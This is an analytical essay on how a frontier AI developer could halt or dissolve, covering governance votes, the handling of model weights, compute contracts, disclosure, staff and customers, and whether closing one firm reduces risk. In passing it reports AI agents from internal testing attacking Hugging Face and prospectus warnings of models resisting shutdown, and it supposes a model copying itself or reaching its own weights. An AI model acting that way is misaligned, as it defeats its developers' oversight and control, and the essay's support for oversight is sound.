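The OpenAI Foundation can fill the company's board with people who favour dissolution, but it is a minority owner and would need other stockholders to approve. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft's stake was 24% in September 2026, down from about 27% after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote on dissolution and Microsoft votes against, the proposal needs the votes of about two-thirds of the remaining shares. Many of those belong to employees and investors who would lose most of their money. OpenAI's charter could change this, for example by giving the Foundation extra votes on dissolution. Without such a rule, investors could probably block it.

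OpenAI's board could halt the company's work in a crisis even if investors voted against dissolving it. Investors do not elect the directors, so they could not make the company resume training models for as long as the Foundation supported the board. The directors would face lawsuits, however, and with no revenue the company would eventually run out of money.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders would have to agree to dissolve the company. The Trust's directors can propose dissolution on their own once the Trust fills its empty board seat. The Trust generally has no vote at the stockholder meeting. Founder LLC would decide the outcome there with 50.1% of the vote, assuming dissolution counts as a general stockholder matter. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the founders' votes extend to stockholder proposals generally. Any four of the seven co-founders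 could therefore approve or block the closure.

Anthropic's other investors could not stop a closure that both groups wanted. Founder LLC can outvote all the Class A holders combined. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry a vote only where the law requires one, and section 275 requires approval only from holders of stock that already has a vote. If the founders' share lapses, the public stockholders will decide instead, and a closure will be much harder to approve.

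If the Trust's directors proposed dissolution and the founders objected, the founders might not only vote against it but also try to overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to do this. If that reading is right, the Trust could lose its power over the board if its directors call a vote they expect to lose. The directors would do better to order a halt, which needs no stockholder vote, and see whether they can persuade the founders before proposing anything more.

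### Why the weights are the hard part

A closed company's offices and computers are harmless. Its weights can still do everything they did before.

The model weights are among the most valuable things the company owns. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to the bankruptcies of AI companies, puts the investment in a heavily specialised model at tens of millions of dollars, and a frontier model costs far more. The guide also describes internal records, such as chat archives, code repositories and files that show how engineers solved hard problems, as valuable training data for other companies' models. These records also matter to a board concerned with safety, because a competent team with the code, the data and the engineers' notes could rebuild a deleted model much faster than a team starting from nothing.

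Cash might run short, and creditors will then want all of this sold. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before its listing, and thezvi puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If suppliers proved losses equal to a sixth of those commitments, they could claim nearly all of that money, and stockholders would get nothing unless the liquidators sold the models.

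The company may not control every copy of the weights. A cloud provider that serves a model to customers has the weights on its machines, even if encryption keeps its staff from reading them. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to offer its products through any cloud provider, which could spread its models across more companies' computers. Backups and versions being tested are additional copies. In July, OpenAI's staff missed one version of a model family they were trying to shut down, even though they were searching systems they ran themselves.

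### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Closing OpenAI would require dealing with Microsoft as an owner, a creditor and a licensee. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to Infobae. Microsoft's licence is the greater obstacle, because it would continue even if OpenAI paid the debt.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the licence in October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The rights cover the weights, the model architecture, the software that runs the models and the software for fine-tuning them (adapting them with further training).

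A separate set of rights covers OpenAI's confidential research methods, as well as models meant only for research or internal use. Under the October terms, these rights end when an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's announcement does not mention the weights, the guardrails or the expert panel. The October terms on those points probably still apply, since the companies called the new deal an amendment.

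If OpenAI dissolved in January 2027, its three-year winding-up period would end in January 2030, when Microsoft's licence would still have almost three years to run. Dissolution does not by itself cancel a contract, so even if OpenAI deleted every copy in its possession, Microsoft could lawfully keep running any model it already had and build on it. The October agreement lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has declared AGI, the only limit OpenAI describes is a cap on computing power, set well above what developers used to train the leading models of the time.

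A board has a better chance of containing a dangerous prototype that OpenAI has never released. Microsoft's rights to such a model should end by 2030, and it may have those rights without having a copy, so the directors should find out whether it has one. If it does not, they could seal OpenAI's copies and deal with Microsoft's claim for damages later. For a released model, they would have to persuade Microsoft to give up its copy, probably for a large payment, or ask a government to order it to do so.

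### Selling, sealing, transferring or deleting

Selling the model weights would raise the most money but do the least to reduce the danger, because the buyer could use the model and train it further. The likely buyers are rival developers and cloud companies, since few others have the computers to run a frontier model. Selling substantially all of the company's assets before dissolution would also require a stockholder vote on at least 20 days' notice.

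Directors of a PBC could try to sell to a safer buyer at a lower price, and the *Drakes Landing* ruling suggests that they need not take the highest bid. They could make the buyer promise not to train the model further and to let outside evaluators inspect it. But the seller will cease to exist within a few years, so the contract should give the right to enforce those promises to an organization that will outlast it, such as a charity.

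A sale might also bring in less than creditors hope. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that some licences for training data may end when a developer becomes insolvent, and that courts have not decided whether a model trained on that data can still be used afterwards. A buyer who runs a model trained on unlicensed work may face copyright claims.

Sealed storage means keeping an encrypted copy of the weights on machines with no network connection and dividing the key among several people so that no one can decrypt it alone. The weights could still be stolen, or someone could later decide to unseal them. But creditors keep an asset that could be sold, and safety researchers can examine the model under guard. Unless the charter says otherwise, section 271(c) lets a board transfer assets to a wholly owned subsidiary without a stockholder vote. The directors could therefore put the weights in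 a subsidiary with its own board and no other business, although the parent would still control it.

Storing the weights works well while the developer is halted but badly after it dissolves, because the trust or other body that takes over its affairs may exist only to finish winding them up, not to guard a dangerous object for decades. The weights would need a permanent owner before the company dissolves. Waiting does make creditors' claims easier to settle, because a model loses commercial value as competitors release better ones. After two or three years, creditors might accept a small payment for weights they would have fought over at the start.

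A public body, such as a government laboratory, could be that permanent owner. The laboratory would outlast the company and could admit researchers from many institutions. But governments have their own uses for dangerous models, and a system that is good at breaking into computers would interest any intelligence agency. The transfer would lower the risk only if the laboratory could refuse agencies' requests to use the model. A solvent PBC might justify giving the weights away, but if the company cannot pay its debts, creditors could ask a court to reverse the gift. A government that pays a fair price avoids that problem.

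Deleting the weights removes the danger only from the copies the company can find, and if the code and data survive, somebody could train the model again. Deletion also deprives creditors of whatever the weights would have sold for, and researchers of the chance to learn why the model became dangerous, which could help other developers avoid building a similar one.

Sealed storage is usually the best first step because it removes most of the immediate danger and leaves every other choice open, including deletion. Directors should delete the weights immediately only if they have reason to think storage will fail, for example because a thief or the model itself already has access to the systems where the weights are kept.

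### Whether directors may destroy the weights

Directors' duties limit a board's power to destroy the company's property, though no Delaware statute described here forbids it. The limits depend mainly on the type of company and whether it can pay its debts.

In a solvent PBC, section 365(b)'s protection for balancing decisions would also cover a decision to delete the weights. A stockholder would probably argue that sealed storage would have dealt with the danger and kept the asset, which is a stronger argument than denying the danger. Directors who intend to delete should ask a security expert whether storage would be safe, and record why they rejected it. With that record they would probably win, but if they never considered storage, a judge could find that they had not informed themselves.

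Directors of an ordinary corporation would have to give a reason tied to stockholders' interests, such as the damages the company would owe if someone stole the model. That reason is credible when the danger is great, but less convincing if a buyer has just offered $50 billion for the weights and agreed to take on the liability.

When a company cannot pay its debts, its creditors may sue on its behalf over losses that directors caused it. They would argue that by deleting the weights, the directors destroyed an asset that could have helped repay them. The statutory balancing provision still protects a PBC's board in principle, but no court has tested that protection against unpaid creditors. A board that may have to delete the weights should do so while the company can still pay everyone it owes.

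The duty to preserve evidence is another obstacle to deleting the weights. It applies once a company can foresee litigation, and a company that closes because its model is dangerous can hardly claim that it foresaw none. The weights may be the best evidence of what the model could do. Deleting them could bring court penalties and, if an official investigation is under way, possibly a criminal charge. The directors can ask the judge for permission to delete them and offer to keep test results and records of the model's behaviour. If there is no time to ask, they would have to rely on the emergency as their defence.

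### What a wind-down plan would have to contain

Most of this work is too slow to begin in a crisis. A developer that wanted its board to have a real option of closing would need a written plan, approved in calmer times, that covers at least these matters:

- The evidence that would lead the board to consider closing, and who can call the meeting.
- A register of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud providers, partners and outside evaluators, with the name of the person who can lock or delete each one. Staff should test it by trying to find a copy that is missing from it.
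- Contract terms that oblige cloud providers and licensees to seal or return their copies if the developer closes for safety reasons. A developer has to negotiate these when it signs or renews a contract, because afterwards the partner has little reason to agree.
- A named custodian for the weights that has already accepted the task, and a separate decision about the code, training data and research records.
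- Enough money, out of reach of ordinary spending, to pay security staff and a small engineering team for several years.
- Drafts of the board resolution, the notice to stockholders, the letter to creditors and the petition to the Court of Chancery, with an estimate of the reserves the court might demand.

The board should also avoid pledging the weights as security for a loan. Section 272 lets directors pledge the company's assets without stockholder approval, unless the charter says otherwise. If the company then defaults, the lender can sell the weights without the company's consent, even if the directors had planned to keep them sealed.

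No frontier AI developer is known to have published a plan of this kind. Developers may have private plans, and they would have good reason to keep secret where the weights are and who holds the keys, but they could publish the rest. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is a warning to investors, reported by NDTV Profit, that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurts stockholders in the near term. The warning would help Anthropic's directors in court, because people who bought the shares knew of the risk, but it contains no instructions for engineers about the weights.

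## Contracts, debts, staff and customers that make a stop costly

A halt can stop the work within days, but the developer must still pay most of its bills. The largest is for computing power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, as Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports, and Anthropic may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed price.

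### Paying for idle computers

Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the machines. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount and pays any shortfall in cash. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its contract with Amazon has a similar clause. If Anthropic stopped using Amazon's cloud after spending $10 billion of the $110 billion minimum, it would still owe the other $100 billion, in effect a termination charge.

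Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the terms of the largest deals:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI, the former xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
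| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not repair it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After such a breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
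| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | After such a breach or missed delivery milestones; either side can end most of the deal if Lambda does not secure its site in time |

None of these exits covers a developer that stops because its own model is dangerous, so it would probably still owe payment under these contracts. Contracts often have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when something outside its control, such as a war or an earthquake, prevents it from performing. A board's decision to stop is within the company's control. A government order to stop would fit such a clause better, though many clauses still require the customer to pay. Judges can also release a party from a contract that an unforeseen event has made pointless, but Anthropic could hardly call a dangerous model unforeseen, because it has warned investors about one.

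The SpaceXAI deal is the exception because Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice. At full delivery the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, so the notice period would cost roughly $9 billion. But SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic, can give the same notice. A developer that wants all its contracts to be this easy to leave has to accept that its suppliers could leave too.

Suppliers might settle for less than the full amount if they could rent the machines to somebody else. Demand for computing power currently exceeds supply, and Financial Express quotes Anthropic's warning that it competes with some of the world's largest technology companies for computing power. A developer that stopped alone could therefore probably hand back much of its capacity on tolerable terms. If the danger led the whole industry to slow down, however, many developers would hand back capacity at once, and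 few would want to rent it.

OpenAI is unlisted and has published much less about its contracts. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its best-known project, Stargate, is a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI is expected to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX, as CNA notes. These partners may still resist a halt, because any that have borrowed to build a data centre for OpenAI need its rent to repay their lenders.

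### How long the money would last

A simple formula gives the time a halted developer has:

*weeks until the cash runs out = cash left after one-off payments ÷ (weekly bills − weekly revenue)*

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in cash and $1.2 billion in weekly revenue. It pays $1.1 billion a week for computing power under contracts it cannot cancel, and $0.2 billion a week for wages and everything else. If it stops its main products, it loses all its revenue and has to refund $4 billion to customers who paid in advance. If it stops only frontier training, it keeps selling older models.

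| What the invented developer does | Cash after one-off payments | Weekly bills minus revenue | Weeks until it cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops its products | $46 billion | $1.3 billion | 35 |
| Stops its products, and lenders demand $20 billion at once | $26 billion | $1.3 billion | 20 |
| Stops its products, and rents out idle computers for $0.4 billion a week | $46 billion | $0.9 billion | 51 |
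| Stops only frontier training, and revenue holds steady | $50 billion | $0.1 billion | 500 |
| Stops only frontier training, and revenue halves every 26 weeks | $50 billion | $0.1 billion at first, rising towards $1.3 billion | 67 |

In the last case, the developer earns about $37 billion over the 67 weeks and spends $87 billion. Its money could last 67 weeks or nearly ten years, depending on how quickly customers abandon models that no longer improve.

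Customers would probably leave fairly fast. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. Some customers moved to those models only because they were available, so the figure does not mean that an ageing model loses 80% of its revenue in six months. But freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by only about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and prices for processing text have fallen 97% since the end of 2024. A developer selling last year's model would soon have to compete with free ones.

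A training halt could nevertheless raise revenue at first. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic says it has had more demand than it can serve, so it could use some of the idle training machines to serve paying customers. That would make the first few months of a halt much cheaper than the computing bill suggests.

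Anthropic could survive a full stop longer than the invented firm. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, The Tech Portal reports, and expected another $84.6 billion from its listing and a private share sale, for a total of about $216 billion. That estimate predates its decision to enlarge the offering and raise the price. Its computing commitments are $70.7 billion in the first year, then average roughly $117 billion a year until the end of 2030 if half of all the commitments fall due by then. With no revenue, the $216 billion would cover these bills for a little over two years. Wages, refunds, debts and lawsuits would use up the money sooner, but it would last longer if Anthropic could cancel or hand back some capacity.

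### Lenders

A company that is losing cash slowly during a halt can lose it suddenly if its lenders demand early repayment. A loan agreement lists events of default, such as a missed payment or a broken promise about the company's finances, and any of them lets the lenders demand the whole loan back at once. Many agreements also count a default on another debt, so one missed payment can let several lenders demand repayment together. Some count ceasing a main line of business, in which case the halt itself would be a default.

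Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth than it expects could make defaults under its financing agreements more likely, because its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this among the prospectus's main risks. A long stop to sales surely could also lead to a default. Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, as thezvi notes, so new loans after a halt would be expensive.

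Some of Anthropic's funding also depends on continued expansion. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a computing capacity milestone, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If the board stopped adding capacity, the company could lose the next instalment just when it needed cash.

Directors can lower this risk before a crisis by asking lenders to agree in the contract that a temporary safety halt is not a default as long as the company keeps paying. Lenders might charge for this, but a developer with $131.8 billion in cash is in a good position to ask.

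### What a listed developer must tell investors

A private company can halt a training run without announcing it, but a listed company must soon disclose a halt that affects its finances. It has four business days to report the end of a major contract, a decision to close a business at material cost, or a default that lets lenders demand early repayment, the same deadline as for a chief executive's departure. Nasdaq also requires companies to publish important news promptly, though they may delay briefly if they can keep it confidential. When markets are open, they must alert the exchange at least ten minutes before publishing.

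Nasdaq may then halt trading in the shares so that investors can read the news. If the price still moves too far too fast, trading pauses automatically for five minutes. Neither measure stops the price from falling. A board that can choose its timing would stop the run on a Friday evening and publish its reasons before trading opens on Monday. It generally could not brief a few large stockholders in between unless they agreed to keep the information secret, because Regulation FD restricts companies from giving important information to selected investors first.

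Investors would almost certainly sue after a large fall in the share price, but the fall alone would not give them a claim. Under the main anti-fraud rule, they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss. Directors who halt a model after learning of a danger, and promptly say so, have done little that would support such a claim. They would be much more exposed if they had kept telling investors that the model was safe while holding evidence that it was not. The rule therefore gives directors of a listed developer a reason to disclose a danger early.

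People who bought shares in a recent listing have an easier claim. They must prove that the prospectus was materially false or incomplete when it took effect, but not that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's listing involved about 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $40, buyers could claim at most about $42 billion. The real figure would be lower, because Anthropic could argue that the halt rather than any false statement caused the fall, and because claimants must trace their shares to the listing, which is difficult once employees and early investors have sold other shares into the same market.

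The prospectus gives Anthropic a good defence. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that resist shutdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies sometimes get into trouble for describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, but Mint reports that Anthropic admits in its first risk factor that its models "have in the past behaved" in unintended ways. A plaintiff's lawyer would prefer thezvi's view that the document downplays both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Much would depend on when the directors first saw the evidence. A halt in early 2027 over a danger that staff had reported before 18 November would look very bad.

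### Staff who can sell their shares

OpenAI's employees in 2023 depended on share sales that the company arranged, but Anthropic's employees can increasingly sell on the open market. A lock-up agreement bars most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, until about mid-May 2027, and bars the co-founders and the largest holders for up to a year. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

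A halt during the lock-up would hurt employees most, because they could not sell the shares still locked up as the price fell. Those who knew of the danger beforehand could not legally sell even their other shares, because trading on important unpublished information is a crime. The listing probably makes thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026), so a board that halted in early 2027 could expect strong opposition from staff.

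After the lock-up, the effect on loyalty is harder to predict. An employee who has sold most of their shares loses less from a halt and may be more willing to support one. But they can also afford to leave, and their remaining vested shares keep their market value wherever they work. A rival could therefore hire them without buying out those shares, an expense Microsoft faced with OpenAI's staff in 2023.

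The founders' position is similar. Mint reports that each can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep a vote in Founder LLC. Founders who did this would still control the general stockholder vote but would have much less money at stake in a halt. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges make greed a weaker motive, but a founder who plans to spend billions on good causes can sincerely see a lower share price as a loss to the world.

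Researchers who oppose a halt can join a rival within days, because California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor and most American workers can resign without notice. Trade secret law forbids them to take the code or the weights, but they will still remember which methods worked. If the board has halted a model because a new training method made it dangerous, each departure could spread that method.

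The board can offer staff money to stay. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so paying each of them $1 million to remain for a year would cost $5.3 billion, or 4% of its cash. That would persuade many of them, but it might not persuade the few senior researchers who know the most, since a competitor could offer them far more.

Money can also keep departing employees quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Directors need to hear from employees who resign over safety, because they no longer have a manager to please.

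Dismissing even a few safety staff can leave a board much less informed. The directors lose the people who ran the tests, and the remaining staff learn that they can lose their jobs for raising an alarm. The board then depends more on reports from managers who want the work to continue. A halt could lead to such dismissals, since a company short of cash tends to cut teams that bring in no revenue. Directors could require management to notify the safety committee before any safety researcher leaves, and to let a committee member interview that person alone.

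California's SB 53 forbids the largest developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires an anonymous channel whose reports reach directors at least once a quarter. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack took less than three months, so a quarterly report could easily have missed them. Directors should receive serious reports the same day.

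### Customers and staged withdrawal

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 of them at least $1 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Many build the models into their own products, so people who have never heard of the developer may depend on them. A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' records for the night shift, and a tax office might use one to sort urgent letters. If the model is shut down mid-shift, the doctors have to read every record themselves, and some will miss things. Anthropic also gives vetted organisations a version called Mythos for cybersecurity and biomedical research, and withdrawing it could leave defenders exposed to attackers who use other companies' models.

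Many customers could switch suppliers within days. Yeni Şafak reports that open models processed more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13% in April. This suggests that software firms change models readily. A hospital that has to validate a new system before using it on patients could need months to switch. Customers like this would suffer most from a stop and be the most likely to persuade a government to demand that the service continue.

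Staged withdrawal is the proposed answer. A board could put the restrictions and fallbacks that O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend in this order:

1. Within the first hour, staff stop training and the company's own use of the model. No customer loses anything.
2. Within a day, they switch off the functions that create the danger, such as hacking tools or the ability to act on the internet unsupervised, and block users whom they cannot identify.
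3. Within a week, they move nearly all customers to an older model that outside evaluators consider safe, and accept no new customers for the dangerous one.
4. Over the next one to three months, a short list of hospitals, public bodies and similar users keeps limited access, with staff monitoring every use and a fixed end date for each.

The first step deserves emphasis because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, and concern for customers was no reason to continue that testing. The third step also preserves revenue, which moves the developer from the table's 35-week case towards its 67-week case. This step requires the cloud companies' help, because 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

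Staged withdrawal keeps the model in use longer and gives opponents of the halt time to organise. If the model is already helping somebody build a weapon, or is copying itself to other computers, the board should cut off everyone at once and accept the harm to customers. In less urgent cases, a few weeks of restricted use is usually less dangerous than an immediate cutoff, provided staff have switched off the functions that caused the alarm. Hospitals should know beforehand which case would apply to them. A developer can write this into their contracts and run an annual test in which the hospitals work for a day without the model.

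### Why the pauses of 2026 cost so little

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without visible commercial harm. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Its revenue still rose 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, and in November it completed the largest stock market listing on record. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to a source cited by Reuters. Directors can cite these figures if they are told that any pause would ruin the company.

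The figures are weak evidence about the effects of a long stop, though, because both companies kept selling their existing models and the pauses were too short for products to become outdated or for many staff to leave. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, but thezvi attributes its difficulties mainly to unpopular models and a strong competitor, and nobody has shown that the pause contributed.

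A halt costs more per week the longer it lasts. In the first month, the developer mostly wastes computing time. After four to six months, it is selling models that free ones can match, and its researchers have had several job offers. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones, and a long training halt would prevent it from doing so. A rich developer can probably afford to stop frontier training for several months. No frontier developer has tried to stop for a year. The invented firm in the table, whose revenue halves every six months, would run out of money about 15 months after it stopped.

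## Whether closing one developer would reduce the risk

A board that can afford to close the company still has to consider whether closing it would make anyone safer. The danger from the company's own work would end, but other developers would carry on, and they could hire its staff, serve its customers and rent its computers.

### Why closing might help

Warnings about AI are easy to make. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer paused. Since then, insiders such as Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano have put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, while the companies they serve kept training models. An outsider could fairly conclude that the companies don't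 quite believe these estimates.

Closing would be much harder to dismiss. Economists call an act a costly signal if it costs so much that only someone who meant it would do it, and few signals could cost more than giving up a $1 trillion business because nobody knows how to make its product safe. Legislators would want to know what the directors had seen. Rival boards would have to explain to their own staff why they were continuing after another developer had proved that it was possible to stop first.

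Few people know how to train a frontier model, so if closing one developer led several hundred of them to stop, progress would probably slow even if no politician noticed the closure. That would happen only if they didn't join a competitor.

A director may also believe it is wrong to build something that could kill everyone, even if others might build it. To that director, the effect on total risk doesn't matter. But the OpenAI Foundation's duty is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. That duty concerns results, so its directors have to consider whether closing the company would reduce the risk.

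Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, treats closing as a last resort in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). He imagines a responsible developer called Magma, which tries either to build AI that it can trust to take over safety research from people, or to help bring about a long, coordinated pause. If it can do neither, its remaining option is to give up its place at the frontier, which Clymer calls self-destruction. A real board would find it hard to recognise when it had reached that point. A company that always hopes its next safety technique will work never concludes that it has failed, so directors would need to write down beforehand what evidence would count as failure.

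### Why it might not

Rivals would probably take on many of a closed developer's customers and staff. In 2023, Microsoft was ready to hire all of OpenAI's employees. The cheapest way to close would also help rivals most, because the company would hand back its computers and the suppliers would rent them to its competitors. The company could avoid this by keeping the machines idle or using them only for safety research, but that would be enormously expensive.

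The company most likely to close is also the one that worries most about safety. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* makes this objection to pausing alone. In a passage Felstead quotes, it says a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It also warns that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers catch up.

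Anthropic's chief executive claims that a careful company improves the others by competing with them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. If he is right, closing Anthropic would end a useful influence on the industry. However, the evidence is his own account, and he has a great deal to lose if the company closes. He also concedes that a company at the front speeds up the field.

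Closing the company would also end its safety research. The company could instead stop building better models and spend its remaining money studying the ones it has. Amodei (2026) makes a good case for such research in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Researchers could study these models for years without training a successor, although they might miss dangers that appear only in more capable models.

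The public could also misread the reason for a closure. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and critics would say that it had lost the race and was using safety as an excuse. A rival's chief executive could tell investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had lost its nerve, then announce a new safety method and ask for more money. No well-known company of this size has closed because its product endangered the public, so no precedent shows which explanation most people would accept.

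The closest evidence comes from September 2026, and it is mixed. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns went mainstream after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. If one resignation can do that, a closure would surely get attention. But the attention in September did not produce agreement. President Trump rejected a slowdown even after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for slower progress, and China's *Global Times* described that call as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

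### The argument that someone else will build it

Every developer can use the case against closing. As Felstead observes, each may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be the most careful, and an argument that justifies every developer in continuing, however dangerous the work becomes, doesn't help a board decide when to stop.

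Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he believes safe AI is possible, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In that passage, he names no test result or date that would change his mind. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to say publicly what would trigger a stop and whether it would hold if competitors continued. A board that relies on the replacement argument should be able to answer both questions.

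Whether rivals would replace a closed company's work is a question of fact. Even if they would, people can misuse that as a reason not to act. A board should still halt a dangerous model that nobody else has trained, even when closing the whole company would achieve little.

### A small model with invented numbers

Suppose the total risk from all developers today is 100 points, so that each point is 1% of the present risk, whatever that risk may be. Then:

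*fall in total risk = firm's share × (1 − fraction rivals replace) + gain from the signal − loss of safety work*

In the starting case, the firm accounts for 30 points of risk and rivals replace 90% of that, so closing it removes 3 points. The signal raises the chance of an effective agreement among the other developers by 5 percentage points. Such an agreement would remove 40 points, so the signal lowers expected risk by another 2. Losing the firm's safety research and its influence adds 8 points, so closing raises total risk by 3 points.

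All these numbers are invented. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Firm's risk not replaced | Gain from the signal | Loss of safety work | Effect of closing on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 8 | Up 3 |
| The firm's share is 50 points | 5 | 2 | 8 | Up 1 |
| Rivals replace 70% | 9 | 2 | 8 | Down 3 |
| Rivals are less careful and replace 120% | −6 | 2 | 8 | Up 12 |
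| The signal raises the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points | 3 | 8 | 8 | Down 3 |
| Most safety work continues | 3 | 2 | 2 | Down 3 |

The firm's share matters least, because rivals take over nearly all of it. It would have to exceed 60 points for closing the firm to reduce the risk. Closure would also reduce the risk if rivals replaced less than 80% of that share, if the signal added more than 12.5 percentage points to the chance of an agreement, or if the lost safety work raised the risk by less than 5 points.

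A board can do little about how governments interpret its signal, but it has some control over the other two figures. Suppose it stops frontier training, keeps its safety researchers at work and keeps enough staff and computers to bring replacement down to 80%. If the loss of safety work is then 2 points, total risk falls by 6 points. On these assumptions, as long as the company has money, ending frontier work and keeping the company running is better than dissolving it.

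The model leaves out how long replacement takes. Even if rivals eventually replace everything the closed company did, they may need months, and the delay is valuable if somebody uses it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Closing one company would probably add much less time than that.

### What company leaders said about slowing down alone

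In 2026, people throughout the industry said they wanted to slow down but could not do so alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down unilaterally. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

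On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not have prevented the July attack, which came from internal testing.

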